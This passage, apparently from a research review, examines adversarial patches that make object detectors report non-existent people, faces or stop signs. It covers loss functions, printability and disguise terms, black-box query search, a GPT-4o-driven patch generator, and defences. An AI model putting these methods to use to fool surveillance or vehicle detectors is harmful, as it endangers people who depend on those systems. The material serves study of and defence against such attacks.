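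The photographs may also have been harder than the simulation. A patch typically filled about 2% of the pixels in an *APRICOT* photograph. If the simulation's "5 to 50%" refers to area, most of the printed patches were smaller in the image than any in the simulation, but if it refers to width, they were well within the range. With all ten classes pooled, no pairing of patch and detector produced the intended class in more than 17% of the photographs.

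### Smoothness, printability and disguise

Many makers of physical patches add a smoothness term to the loss, because the camera's blur may destroy a pattern that depends on sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels. The usual choice is total variation. For each pixel, the program takes the differences in colour from the neighbours below and to the right, squares both, adds them and takes the square root. It then sums the results over the whole patch. Total variation is zero for a patch of a single colour and high for random noise.

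An attack's success can depend on fine detail in the image. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) made faint changes to whole images that lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 83.4% to 0.6%. Shrinking the altered images from 416 to 352 pixels across raised the mAP to 25.3%, while enlarging them to 480 pixels raised it to only 12.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the fine detail that shrinking destroys.

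A printability term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Screens can display some colours that ink on paper can't, such as some very bright greens. For each pixel, the program measures the distance between its colour and the nearest colour on a list of printable ones, and adds these distances to the loss. Thys and colleagues included both terms when they optimised the KU Leuven hiding patch. Ideally, the list comes from the printer and ink that the attacker will use. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) uses measured ink gamuts, the ranges of colour that inks can produce.

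Both terms weaken the attack somewhat, because they draw the patch away from the pattern that would raise the person score most. In the invented example, if the printable colours allow each value to change by only 0.4 instead of 0.6, the patch adds 3.0 to the logit and the score is 0.27, so the detector reports nothing at a threshold of 0.3. A smoothness term has a similar effect wherever following the gradient would make one pixel lighter and its neighbour darker.

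It is unclear how much penalties on a patch's appearance weaken a real creation patch. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested a variant of their hiding attack with a stronger penalty on conspicuous patches, and its success rate stayed within about one percentage point of the original on all three detectors, though these tests were digital. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) optimised patches to make a detector confuse the colours of traffic lights, and found that a smoothness term and a classification term were enough to produce smooth patches and stable label changes. On two of its datasets, the detectors also reported non-existent objects on the patch, although it was not optimised to cause this.

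Some attackers add a term to the loss that makes the patch resemble an innocent picture. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues disguised their stop-sign patch as a red camellia by adding a term for the distance between the patch and a photograph of the flower. They had first tried other pictures, including a mountain scene, with poor results. The camellia worked better because its colour and structure were closer to a stop sign's. The choice of disguise therefore depends on the target class, and an attacker who wants the detector to report false people might need a different picture.

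### Background patches

The attack in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2019) is closer than most published attacks to one designed to make a detector report people who are not there. It alters a few small regions of the background in a photograph, away from the real objects. The three terms of its loss reduce the scores of correct detections, push their boxes out of place, and create false detections in the background.

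The third term uses candidate boxes that overlap an altered region with an IoU above 0.1 and touch no real object. It is the sum of −log of the highest object-class score in each box. To get false people, Li and colleagues used the score for "person" instead of the highest score. They mention false pedestrian detections in self-driving cars and traffic monitoring as reasons for doing this.

Unlike the *APRICOT* patches, their regions change the photograph almost invisibly. For one-stage detectors, they limited the distortion to a typical change of about 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale. The program chooses where to put the regions and expands them, running for up to 250 iterations per photograph. The result works only for that photograph and requires white-box access, so it could not be used as a printed patch.

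Li and colleagues published one picture with many false people in it, but did not count the false people across their 2,000 test photographs. They measured success by the fall in mAP. On eight one-stage detectors, the attack lowered mAP by about 8% of its original value when it targeted the "person" class, compared with about 38% when any class was allowed. They conclude that false detections of a chosen class are harder to produce than false detections of any class.

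That conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. COCO has 80 classes, so even if false people had reduced the average precision for "person" from 100% to zero, the mAP would have fallen by only 1.25 percentage points. It fell by four points on average, so most of the fall must have come from damage to other classes. An attack that accepts any class can lower the precision of many classes at once, which would reduce mAP further even if it created no more false boxes. Settling the question would require a direct count of false people.

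### Fabrication without a chosen class

The fabrication attack in *TOG* records what the detector reports on the clean image, treats that as the correct answer, and changes the image to increase the detector's ordinary training loss. It takes ten steps, each changing a colour value by at most 0.008, with a limit of 0.031 on the total change to each value. On one version of YOLOv3, the attack lowered mAP from 83.4% to 1.4%.

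Chow and colleagues later simplified the attack. Their version treats an empty scene as the correct answer and increases only the objectness part of the loss. That part is then the sum of −log(1 − *C*) over all candidate boxes, where *C* is a box's objectness, so increasing it raises the objectness of every box. This version also works on Faster R-CNN. Chow and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector reported more boxes than it had on the clean image.

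Neither version includes a target class, so the false boxes may carry any label. To make the detector report people, an attacker would have to set a "person" box as the target and lower the loss instead of raising it. The general formula in both papers allows this, but neither paper reports trying it. Both papers do show that an attacker can raise objectness directly, without targeting a class.

### Searching without access to the model

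All these attacks need the gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have but can estimate from queries. MohajerAnsari and colleagues did this with natural evolution strategies. Their program makes many randomly changed copies of the patch, submits each to the detector, and moves the patch towards the changes that gave the best results. A second part of the program learns which positions in the image are promising. The patch starts small and grows only when progress stalls.

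The attack aimed to suppress the object the detector reported most confidently. It succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, with a patch that typically covered 8.3% of the image. The paper's results table gives a median of 1,079 queries, but its text gives 49.

In principle, the same method could create false people if the program rewarded a rise in the person score at the patch. This is difficult when the detector reports only boxes that score above its threshold. In a hiding attack, the detector already reports the object, so the attacker can watch its score fall. A creation attack starts with an empty wall, for which the detector returns nothing, so the attacker cannot tell which version of the patch is better until a random change produces a weak detection. A very low threshold, or an interface that reveals all the candidate scores, would remove this difficulty.

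An attacker can also make the patch using a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used YOLOv5 as a substitute for the perception model in a simulated self-driving car. When they put the finished camellia patch on a signpost in place of the usual stop sign, the car stopped much as it would have for a real one. The same patch at T-shirt size, worn by one pedestrian, was too small to stop the car. Li and colleagues' background changes barely transferred between one-stage and two-stage detectors, which suggests that a substitute works better if its architecture is similar to the target's.

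### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

The loss has to match the way a detector computes its person score. In the YOLO models discussed here, the score is objectness times class probability, so its negative log is −log(objectness) plus −log(class probability). If a box has an objectness of 0.01 and a person probability of 0.5, these terms are 4.6 and 0.7, so raising objectness can reduce the loss most. The program can reduce both terms together, whereas Eykholt and colleagues dealt with box confidence first in their stop-sign attack.

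Li and colleagues treat SSD as having no separate objectness score. Background is another class, and the class scores for each box add up to 1. The loss therefore only has to raise the "person" score, which lowers the combined score of background and the other classes.

In a two-stage detector, the patch has to succeed at both the proposal stage and the classification stage. Li and colleagues attacked only the first stage of Faster R-CNN. That stage distinguishes objects from background but not people from other objects, so they ran their "person" experiment only on one-stage detectors.

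ShapeShifter attacks the detector's second stage. Its loss averages the classification error over all the proposed regions, because a single stop sign produces several and the attack has to change the label of each. Non-maximum suppression between the two stages interrupts the gradient because it either keeps or discards each proposal. In each iteration, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and computed the gradient through the second stage alone, an approximation they found good enough.

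The approximation suits a stop sign because the first stage proposes a region there anyway. On a bare wall, the first stage may not propose a region at the patch, and then the loss has nothing to act on there. This may not be much of an obstacle, since strong patterns tend to attract candidate boxes. Lee and Kolter found that their hiding patch drew most of YOLOv3's high-confidence candidates to itself. A creation attack also needs only one surviving region, so a loss based on the best-placed region might work better than an average over all of them.

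Transformer detectors such as DETR output a fixed number of predictions and label most of them "no object". A natural creation loss would pick a prediction near the patch and shift its probability from "no object" to "person". This is inferred from the architecture, because searches of recent preprints found no published creation loss for transformer detectors. The closest evidence is from a hiding attack, in which MohajerAnsari and colleagues suppressed the main object in 59.1% of images on YOLOS, a transformer detector, and in 89.7% on Faster R-CNN.

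### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The same searches found no creation attack from 2025 or 2026 that targets the person class. Recent work on person detectors is still mainly about hiding people. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the attacker carries the patch to evade a surveillance system. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) attacks a newer detector, YOLOv10, by alternately optimising patches and retraining the detector to resist them, but its patches are also meant for evasion. The camellia patch is a recent creation attack, but its target class is stop signs.

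The optimization loop needs only a frozen model, a gradient and a target class, so an attacker could change the target from "stop sign" to "person" with a small edit to the code. The resulting patch might not work on a current detector, but the lack of recent attacks doesn't mean that current detectors resist them.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes creation attacks as making a patch resemble a normal object of the target class. The *APRICOT* formula rewards a high score for the target class but has no term for whether the patch looks like such an object to people.

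## Why do optimised patches often come to look like people?

A creation patch often comes to look like its target class during optimisation, although nothing in its loss requires this. The most detailed evidence comes from a hiding attack on a face detector. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) optimised patches only to stop a detector from finding real faces. The patches came to look like faces, and the detector reported them as faces.

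### Patches made to hide faces

Yang and colleagues attacked a one-stage face detector that, like the person detectors described earlier, scores a large number of candidate boxes. They had trained it on WIDER FACE, which contains 32,203 photographs with 393,703 labelled faces. They pasted the same patch over the forehead of every face, scaled to about half the face's width, and optimised the patch for 100 passes through the training photographs.

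Their loss, which they call Patch-IoU, is

*L*(*P*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *S*ᵢ

where *P* is the patch, *S*ᵢ is the face score of candidate box *i*, and the sum runs over the *N* boxes that overlap a real face with an IoU above 0.6. This is part of the detector's own training loss, which the attack makes as large as possible, so the scores on real faces fall. The loss contains no reward for making the patch look like anything.

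Yang and colleagues started their patches from random noise, seven ordinary pictures (including a lemon, a parachute, a bottle and a banana) and three photographs of faces. In every case, the finished patch resembled a face. They describe no test in which viewers judged the patches, so the only evidence for the resemblance is their own inspection and the published pictures.

They then pasted the patches onto the faces in WIDER FACE's validation photographs and ran the detector at a confidence threshold of 0.99. Without a patch, precision was 99.4% and recall was 22.5%. Recall was low because the threshold is strict and many of the labelled faces are hard to detect. On the easiest subset, recall was 73.4%. The table gives precision and recall (%) for each starting image on the full validation set.

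| Starting image | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.4 / 14.2 | 7.3 / 1.4 |
| Parachute | 99.3 / 12.8 | 5.9 / 0.3 |
| Lemon | 99.2 / 13.4 | 1.0 / 0.1 |
| Bottle | 99.4 / 13.9 | 2.6 / 0.5 |
| Banana | 99.4 / 14.1 | 20.3 / 2.0 |
| Face photograph A | 61.8 / 8.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Face photograph B | 83.6 / 10.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 |
| Face photograph C | 98.9 / 10.2 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

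The unoptimised noise patch lowered recall from 22.5% to 14.2% just by covering part of each face. The optimised patch lowered recall to 1.4% and precision to 7.3%, so more than nine in ten of the boxes the detector still reported were false.

Precision alone exaggerates the number of false faces, because it also falls when the detector misses real ones. Combining it with recall gives a rough count. With the optimised noise patch, the detector found 1.4 of every 100 labelled faces, and if these made up 7.3% of its boxes, it also reported about 18 false faces. On the clean photographs, it had found about 22 real faces per 100 and reported almost no false ones, so the patch replaced most of the real detections with false ones. The same calculation gives about 19 false faces per 100 labelled faces for the patch that started as a bottle, 8 for the banana and 5 for the parachute, so the rate varied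 considerably between patches that all looked like faces.

All these figures come from patches on faces. The hair, chin and neck around the patch were still visible, which may have made the detector more likely to report a face there. Yang and colleagues write that face detectors report the finished patches as faces, but they don't give the rate for a patch in an empty scene, which an attacker who wants false detections would need to know.

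The patches still came to resemble faces when Yang and colleagues varied the experiment. They moved the patch to the middle and bottom of the face, made it smaller, tried three larger networks at the core of the detector, and repeated the attack on SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, each trained to find faces. They also split the training photographs into two halves and optimised a patch on each. For most of these variations, they published pictures but not false positive rates.

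### How much a photograph of a face achieves

If a patch works because it looks like a face, a photograph of a face should work too. Yang and colleagues say that pasting one onto a real face causes no significant drop in recall, but their figures suggest that photographs do work, though less well than optimised patches. Recall fell to 14.2% with noise, to between 8.3% and 10.4% with the three face photographs, and to 1.4% with the optimised noise patch. Beyond the drop caused by noise, the photographs lowered recall by 30% to 46% as much as optimisation did.

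The photographs differed more in how often they caused false detections. Photograph A produced about five false faces per 100 labelled ones and photograph B about two. Photograph C produced no more than the clean images did, although it shows a real face. The optimised noise patch produced about 18, more than any of the photographs. Three photographs are a small sample, however, and an attacker could search for one that causes more false detections.

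Optimisation gave less of an advantage when a patch made for one detector was tested on another. A patch optimised on RetinaNet lowered the first detector's recall to 8.5%, about the same as photograph A, though it caused more false faces, about nine per 100. A patch optimised on Faster R-CNN lowered recall to 1.2%, but Yang and colleagues had used their first detector as the proposal stage of that Faster R-CNN, so the two models had much in common.

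The pattern also has to be largely intact to work. When Yang and colleagues cut away half of an optimised patch, recall rose to between 10.1% and 13.8%, depending on which half they removed, and precision rose to at least 89%. Removing a third gave results between those for the half patch and the whole one. With half the patch gone, the false detections nearly disappeared along with the hiding effect, although half a patch would be weaker in any case because it covers less of the face.

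### Why the loss lets the patch become a face

In Yang and colleagues' explanation, a hiding patch has to suppress the many candidate boxes on each face together, much as if it had to fool a group of models at once. Patch-IoU suppresses only the boxes that overlap the real face well. It ignores the boxes on the patch itself, so the patch can take any form that suppresses the others, including a face.

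A patch half as wide and half as high as the face covers a quarter of its area, so a box drawn tightly around the patch has an IoU of 0.25 with the face's box. The loss applies only to boxes with an IoU above 0.6, so it does not penalise the attack when the detector reports the patch as a face, whatever the score.

This explains why the patch can become a face, but not why a face would work better than another pattern. The detector's training suggests a possible reason, which Yang and colleagues did not test. In training, a candidate box counts as background if its IoU with every labelled face is below 0.4. A large box around a much smaller face therefore counts as background, and the detector learns to give it a low score. A small, convincing face on someone's forehead might then lead the detector to treat the larger box around the person's real face as background. This would also explain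 why the face photographs hid more faces than noise did.

Yang and colleagues wanted patches that hide faces without causing false detections, and they changed the loss to get them. Their first version, Patch-Score, selects every box with a score above 0.5, wherever it is, so it also pushes down a false face on the patch. Its weakness is that the selection can include high-scoring background boxes, and the patch then spends part of its effect on them. They proposed two refinements:

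- Patch-Score-Focal multiplies each box's contribution by the square of its score. A box that scores 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and a box that scores 0.5 gets 0.25, so the program concentrates on the boxes closest to being reported.
- Patch-Combination keeps only the boxes that score above 0.5 and also overlap either the real face or the patch with an IoU above 0.3.

The resulting patches did not look like faces, and the detector no longer reported them. Precision was 98.9% with Patch-Score-Focal and 98.7% with Patch-Combination, close to the 99.4% on clean photographs. Recall was 6.1% and 5.4% respectively, so a patch can hide most faces without looking like one. Both patches hid more faces than any of the three photographs did. But the patch that was allowed to look like a face hid even more, with a recall of 1.4%, so the resemblance probably also helps hide faces.

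### Raising a score draws a picture of the class

A creation patch raises the score at the patch directly, so there is a simpler reason for it to resemble its target. Researchers use almost the same procedure to find out what a network has learned. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to an image classifier, a model that gives a whole picture one label, which they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For a class *c*, they looked for the image *I* that maximises

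*S*_c(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖²

where *S*_c is the classifier's raw score for the class, ‖*I*‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of this penalty on extreme values. They started with a blank image, kept the network's weights fixed and changed the pixels by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly moving them in the direction that raises the score. The results were pictures in which they could recognise the class, often with several aspects of its appearance combined in one image.

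To turn this into a creation attack, an attacker replaces the class score with the detector's person score and changes only the patch. Limits on colour and smoothness replace the penalty. The patch then accumulates features the detector associates with people. Since the detector learned these features from photographs of people, some may look human.

The resemblance also depends on which number the attacker maximises. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score because a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of one class also rises when the others become less likely. For example, if there are only two classes, with raw scores of 2 for the target and 0 for the other, the target's probability is 0.88. Either raising the target's score to 4 or lowering the other's to −2 increases that probability to 0.98, but only the first adds more of the target's features to the image.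 When Simonyan and colleagues maximised the probability instead, the pictures were less recognisable. Attacks such as ShapeShifter use the detector's class probabilities, which may be one reason the target is not always visible in their patterns.

Braunegg and colleagues found that some of the *APRICOT* patches contain regions that closely resemble the target class, such as apple-like shapes in a patch meant to be reported as an apple. This did not surprise them, because they had adapted the ShapeShifter method, which resembles the visualisation procedure.

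The ShapeShifter patterns resemble their target objects less consistently. One of the signs that Chen and colleagues designed to be reported as a sports ball appears to have a baseball or tennis ball painted on its upper right corner, and the detector drew its box around that part. The sign designed to be reported as a person has no recognisable human features, yet the detector reported a person in most of the indoor photographs of it.

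ShapeShifter limited how much the stop sign could change, which restricted what the pattern could become. People are also more varied than balls. Thys and colleagues say people are harder to attack than stop signs partly because they differ in clothing, skin colour, size and pose. An image that combines many aspects of people may therefore be harder to recognise than one that combines many aspects of an apple, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

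### The toaster patch

An optimised patch can trigger a model more strongly than a real example of the class. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a round sticker that causes image classifiers to label photographs "toaster". They optimised it with expectation over transformation, using five classifiers at once. For each size tested, they pasted the sticker at random positions into 400 photographs, and did the same with a picture of a real toaster as a control. The sticker changed the label to "toaster" much more often than the picture did.

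The printed sticker also worked when photographed. Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and one of the classifiers labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the sticker on the table, the classifier's label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in full view.

Brown and colleagues attribute this to the way classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn which object is most salient. The patch works by being more salient than anything in the real world. A detector can report every object in the scene, so Brown and colleagues expected it to report a toaster at the patch and still report everything else. They did not test this, but Lee and Kolter's results with the clipped *DPatch* attack are consistent with it.

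For a detector, a stronger-than-real example is a patch that gets a higher score than a genuine object. Yang and colleagues report that their face-like patches scored higher than the real faces beneath them, but the patches partly covered those faces, which lowers the faces' scores. Comparing the patches with the pasted photographs is fairer because both had the same size and position.

Braunegg and colleagues suggest that adversarial patches may have an unnatural "hyper-objectness", meaning that detectors respond to them more strongly than to natural objects. They think this could explain why some *APRICOT* patches still produced detections when photographed from more than 45 degrees to one side. The evidence is thin, since only about 15 photographs were taken at such angles. Nine of them showed patches made for Faster R-CNN, and that detector reported an object at the patch in seven of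 these, but never the intended class.

Neither *APRICOT* nor *ShapeShifter* includes a photograph of a person as a control, so we can't tell whether a patch designed to be reported as a person is more effective than a same-sized photograph of a person.

### What appears in patches that hide people

Patches that hide people also come to look like objects, and the choice of loss affects which objects they resemble. The KU Leuven patch that resembled a teddy bear came from minimising the product of objectness and the probability of "person". Lowering the probability of one class tends to raise that of another, and the detector reported the patch as a teddy bear. Recall with this loss was 39.31%, well above the 26.46% for Thys and colleagues' best patch, which lowered only the objectness and looked less like any particular class. The detector in the face experiments had only the class "face",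 so a patch could not hide a face by resembling an object of another class. This may help to explain why all of those patches came to look like faces.

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) obtained a hiding patch that contained shapes like people and umbrellas. It reminded them of *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, Georges Seurat's painting of a crowded park, and they used a piece of the painting as a control. This control serves much the same purpose for people as the pasted photographs do for faces. They put each patch over the people in photographs and measured YOLOv2's average precision on the person class, which was 63.6% without a patch, 48.0% with plain grey, 43.4% with the Seurat and 10.7% with the optimised patch.

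The painting therefore did only slightly better than grey, even though it looked much like the patch. It did better than grey on the four YOLO models, in one case by less than half a percentage point, and worse on the four versions of Faster R-CNN. A more realistic picture might have a larger effect, since small painted figures do not closely resemble a photograph of a person. But the results indicate that most of the patch's effect came from details the painting lacked.

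### Hiding patches that raise the person score

Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, found that many pixels in person-hiding patches count as evidence for a person rather than against one. They made patches with the KU Leuven method and used Grad-CAM, a technique for finding the parts of an image that support a given output. Grad-CAM computes how much the probability of "person" would change with each of the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that its layers produce. It adds up the maps with these values as weights, keeps the positive part and stretches the result to the size of the image, which gives each pixel a score for how strongly its region supports "person". The highest scores were often on the patch, in both digital images and photographs of printed patches. In a patch made to hide a dog, the pixels had high scores for "dog".

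This is possible because YOLO computes objectness separately from the class. Suppose a real person has an objectness of 0.9 and a person probability of 0.8, which multiply to a score of 0.72. If a patch raises the probability to 0.95 but lowers the objectness to 0.05, the score falls below 0.05 and the detector reports nothing. The KU Leuven loss that Liang and colleagues used penalises only objectness, so it doesn't stop the person probability from rising.

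Liang and colleagues also compared two gradients at each pixel, one for object confidence and one for the Grad-CAM person score. The gradients pointed in opposite directions for 50.3% of the patch pixels, compared with 7.93% of ordinary pixels. They present this as the cause of the effect, since a change that lowers the confidence at such a pixel raises the person score. However, two unrelated gradients would also disagree about half the time. The usual link between looking like an object and looking like a person therefore seems to be missing in the patch, rather than systematically reversed.

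Liang and colleagues suggest that such a patch may hide a person by acting as a phantom person in front of the real one, because the detector has not learned to expect a person inside a person. They caution that they cannot prove this. The idea resembles the possible explanation for the face patches, in which a small face lowers the score of the larger box around it. They don't report that YOLO drew a box around the phantom, so their result does not show that these patches make a detector report people who are not there.

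### A defence based on the person score

Liang and colleagues used the high scores to build a defence. Their program computes the Grad-CAM scores for "person", colours the top 15% of pixels grey and runs the detector on the altered image. Colouring too few pixels leaves the patch working, while colouring too many makes the person disappear as well. They found that colouring 15% to 25% of pixels worked best.

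The defence was tested on 50 images of people hidden by patches and 50 ordinary images of people. Without it, YOLO found everyone in the ordinary images and nobody in the patched ones. With it, YOLO found 46 of the 50 hidden people and still found everyone in the ordinary images. The filter added about 85 milliseconds per image.

An attacker who knows about the filter can get around it. Liang and colleagues adjusted their patches to reduce the total Grad-CAM score by about 70%. They mainly changed pixels that could lower this score without raising the object confidence, and they blurred and darkened the patches to simulate printing. Of the 50 adjusted patches, 28 evaded the filter. So a high person score is not essential for hiding a person, just as looking like a face was not essential for hiding a face.

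Their second defence, which does not depend on the patch's person score, starts with the small block of the image most likely to show a person, then enlarges the region step by step and runs the detector each time. In an ordinary image, a person detected in a small region should still be detected in a larger one. If the detection disappears as the region grows, the program reports an attack. It caught 95 of 100 patched images, including 47 of the 50 with adjusted patches, and raised no false alarms on 100 ordinary images. It took about 1.5 seconds per image, which is too slow to check every frame of a video unless several detectors run in parallel.

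Liang and colleagues tested both defences against attacks on real objects, and neither experiment included a false person in an empty scene. The grey filter might remove a false person, because a creation patch should contain the pixels that most strongly support "person". The second defence would probably miss it, because once the region grows to take in the patch, the detector reports a person and keeps reporting one, as it would for a real person.

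## Must a patch look human to be reported as a person?

A patch does not have to look human for a detector to report it as a person. The ShapeShifter stop sign that Faster R-CNN usually reported as a person indoors had no recognisable human features. But that was a single design on a real object, and a human-like appearance could still matter. Looking human might be enough by itself to make a detector report a person, or it might only raise a patch's person score.

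Looking human is not generally enough, since detectors ignore most illusory faces. A realistic picture usually works, but not on every detector. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, ran five detectors on pictures from text-to-image generators, which draw whatever a written prompt describes. At a threshold of 0.5, four of the detectors reported a fire hydrant in at least 96% of the pictures DALL-E 2 produced when asked for one, but YOLOv5 did so in only 34%.

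### A face that people do not notice

The most direct test of whether a patch must look human concerns faces. In *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, McCoyd and Wagner (2016) wanted an image that the Viola-Jones detector would report as a face but that a nearby guard would not notice. They imagined someone carrying the image through a checkpoint on a notebook cover, so that the security system would count an extra person. Viola-Jones compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a greyscale image. It returns only yes or no for each region, so the attacker has no score to raise and no gradient to follow.

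McCoyd and Wagner altered a photograph of a face to look more like a "cover" picture, such as granite, sand or plain white, hoping that people would stop seeing the face while the detector still found it. Two crude methods failed because the detector lost the face before people did. When they blended the face with granite, the detector lost it once the granite made up more than 16% of the blend, while the two researchers could still see it until the granite reached 58%. With sand, the figures were 8% and 74%. Replacing randomly chosen pixels with granite or sand worked slightly better, but still produced no image in which only the detector found a face.

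The method that worked changes one pixel at a time. The program picks a random pixel, moves its brightness halfway towards that of the cover picture, and runs the detector. If the detector no longer reports a face in the same place, the program undoes the change, so every finished image still triggers the detector. The program stops when no further change succeeds. McCoyd and Wagner judged that the images made with granite, sand and white covers did not stand out as faces, although a grid pattern was visible in some of them.

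The detector no longer found a face when McCoyd and Wagner displayed these images on a tablet in front of a webcam, inside a box that reduced glare. They then measured how the screen and camera altered some test images, and wrote a simulation that added similar blur, noise and changes in brightness and contrast. The program now kept a change only if the detector reported the face in ten out of ten simulated captures. Requiring four out of five had not been strict enough, because over thousands of attempts the program sometimes accepted a harmful change by luck and could not recover afterwards.

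With a white cover, this version produced a scatter of dots that McCoyd and Wagner compare to abstract art. When a webcam viewed the images on a tablet, the detector reported a face in one of them 97% of the time, and in another from later in the same run 70% of the time. The attack failed with a granite cover, because the detection rate through the camera had dropped to zero by 6,000 iterations, while people could still see the face until about 9,000. The paper's abstract describes images that work when printed and photographed, but the experiments used a tablet screen, so they don't show whether a paper copy would work.

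The evidence about what people see is weaker than the evidence about the detector, because McCoyd and Wagner were the only judges. They knew where to look for the face, which should have made it easier to spot, but they also wanted the attack to succeed. They acknowledge that the images which worked through the camera were less well hidden than the earlier ones.

The dots also come from a photograph of a face, and they must keep enough of its pattern of light and dark to pass the detector's brightness comparisons. One of the failed attempts suggests that this pattern overlaps with the one people use to recognise a face. McCoyd and Wagner moved the pixels to which the detector was least sensitive furthest towards the cover. The main features of the face remained, and people could easily recognise it.

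### Images evolved from noise

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images without starting from a picture of the target class. The algorithm made random changes to a population of images and kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. They mainly attacked AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

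Nguyen and colleagues began with random noise and changed pixels independently. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was 21.59%, but for 45 classes the program found images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. These images looked like television static. Nguyen and colleagues say that people might make out a trace of the class in some of them once told what it was, but would not recognise it otherwise.

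In a second version, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. The median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. This encoding can produce recognisable images, as visitors to a website had shown by using it to breed pictures they liked. So the encoding does not explain why people could not recognise the images that fooled AlexNet.

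Many of the patterned images did contain features of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. To get a high score, an image needs only the features that distinguish its class from the others. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from such images, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised the score, even in arrangements that no real object has. They conclude that these networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than an object's overall structure. If person detectors work the same way, a patch could be reported as a person because it contains fragments of clothing, skin or limbs, even if they don't form a figure.

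This is harder to apply to person detectors for two reasons. First, a detector, unlike AlexNet, can report nothing. Second, the attack worked less well for some classes. Images evolved for breeds of dog and cat scored poorly, perhaps because AlexNet had seen so many dogs and cats in training or because any image that resembled one breed also resembled similar breeds. If the amount of training data is the reason, a detector trained on very large numbers of people might also be harder to fool this way.

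### Blue stop signs and abstract art

Sato and colleagues ran a related test on more recent detectors, including the transformer detector DETR. They prompted image generators to draw an object but change a feature that people use to recognise it. They requested a square stop sign, a blue one, one with "hello" on it, or one with a checkerboard pattern, and some prompts combined all four changes. The attacker doesn't need access to the detector or any optimisation.

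They also showed some of the pictures to 82 people and asked whether the object was there. The table gives results for pictures from the generator DeepFloyd IF. The first number in each cell is the percentage of pictures in which the detectors reported the object, averaged over the five detectors, and the second is the percentage of people who answered yes.

| Feature changed | Stop sign | Fire hydrant | Horse |
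|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 / 56 | 96 / 57 | 88 / 59 |
| Shape | 66 / 19 | 52 / 1 | 90 / 7 |
| Colour | 88 / 11 | 88 / 31 | 68 / 14 |
| Text | 88 / 7 | – | – |
| Pattern | 82 / 25 | 88 / 48 | 52 / 2 |
| All of these | 32 / 8 | 47 / 2 | 26 / 7 |
| Real photographs | – / 65 | – / 88 | – / 82 |

Sato and colleagues conclude from the row for text that detectors report a stop sign in 88% of these pictures while 93% of people do not see one. The contrast is real but probably smaller than that. Only 65% of people said yes to photographs of actual stop signs, which means many of them were applying a stricter test than whether they could tell what the picture showed. According to a later paper, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), they were asked whether there was a "real" stop sign in the image. Someone who recognises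 a stop sign with the wrong word on it could honestly answer no. When the later researchers asked 121 people the same question about pictures that kept the word "STOP", 68% said yes. The word therefore seems to affect people's answers much more than it affects the detectors.

The two percentages also come from different sets of pictures. People saw three pictures per prompt, all chosen because they had fooled at least one detector, while the detection rates cover 50 pictures per prompt. "Stop sign" is the only road sign class in COCO, so a detector trained on COCO has no better label for a blue square sign on a pole. Ordinary signs of other kinds would be a useful control.

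Sato and colleagues think the generated pictures contain patterns that people don't notice but detectors associate with the object. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs processed to remove such patterns. Both identified 93% of the ordinary generated stop signs. When the prompts changed all four features, accuracy fell to 78% for the first classifier and 61% for the second. A gap in this direction would be expected if the first classifier was using the hidden patterns, but they say the result does not settle the cause.

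The effect also appeared in a commercial system. Sato and colleagues chose 11 of the pictures that detectors had given high scores, printed them on ordinary paper, and held them in front of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a stop sign for eight of them, though the attack was less reliable at other distances.

*MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that tries to produce such pictures automatically. GPT-4o, a language model, writes a prompt for an image generator. Its instructions call for an image that a detector will assign to a chosen class and that people will take for "abstract art". GPT-4o then chooses the image's position and size in a street scene, and the program runs the detector on the scene. If the detector's confidence is too low or the placement looks unnatural, GPT-4o revises the prompt and tries again.

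Across six street scenes, the detectors reported a stop sign for 66% to 96% of the finished patches at a threshold of 0.5. One of the detectors, YOLOv10, released in 2024, did so for 74% to 92%. In one scene, patches made without the check against the detector succeeded about 5% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the full method. Putting the right word in the prompt for an abstract picture is therefore usually not enough, and the attacker has to search for a picture that works.

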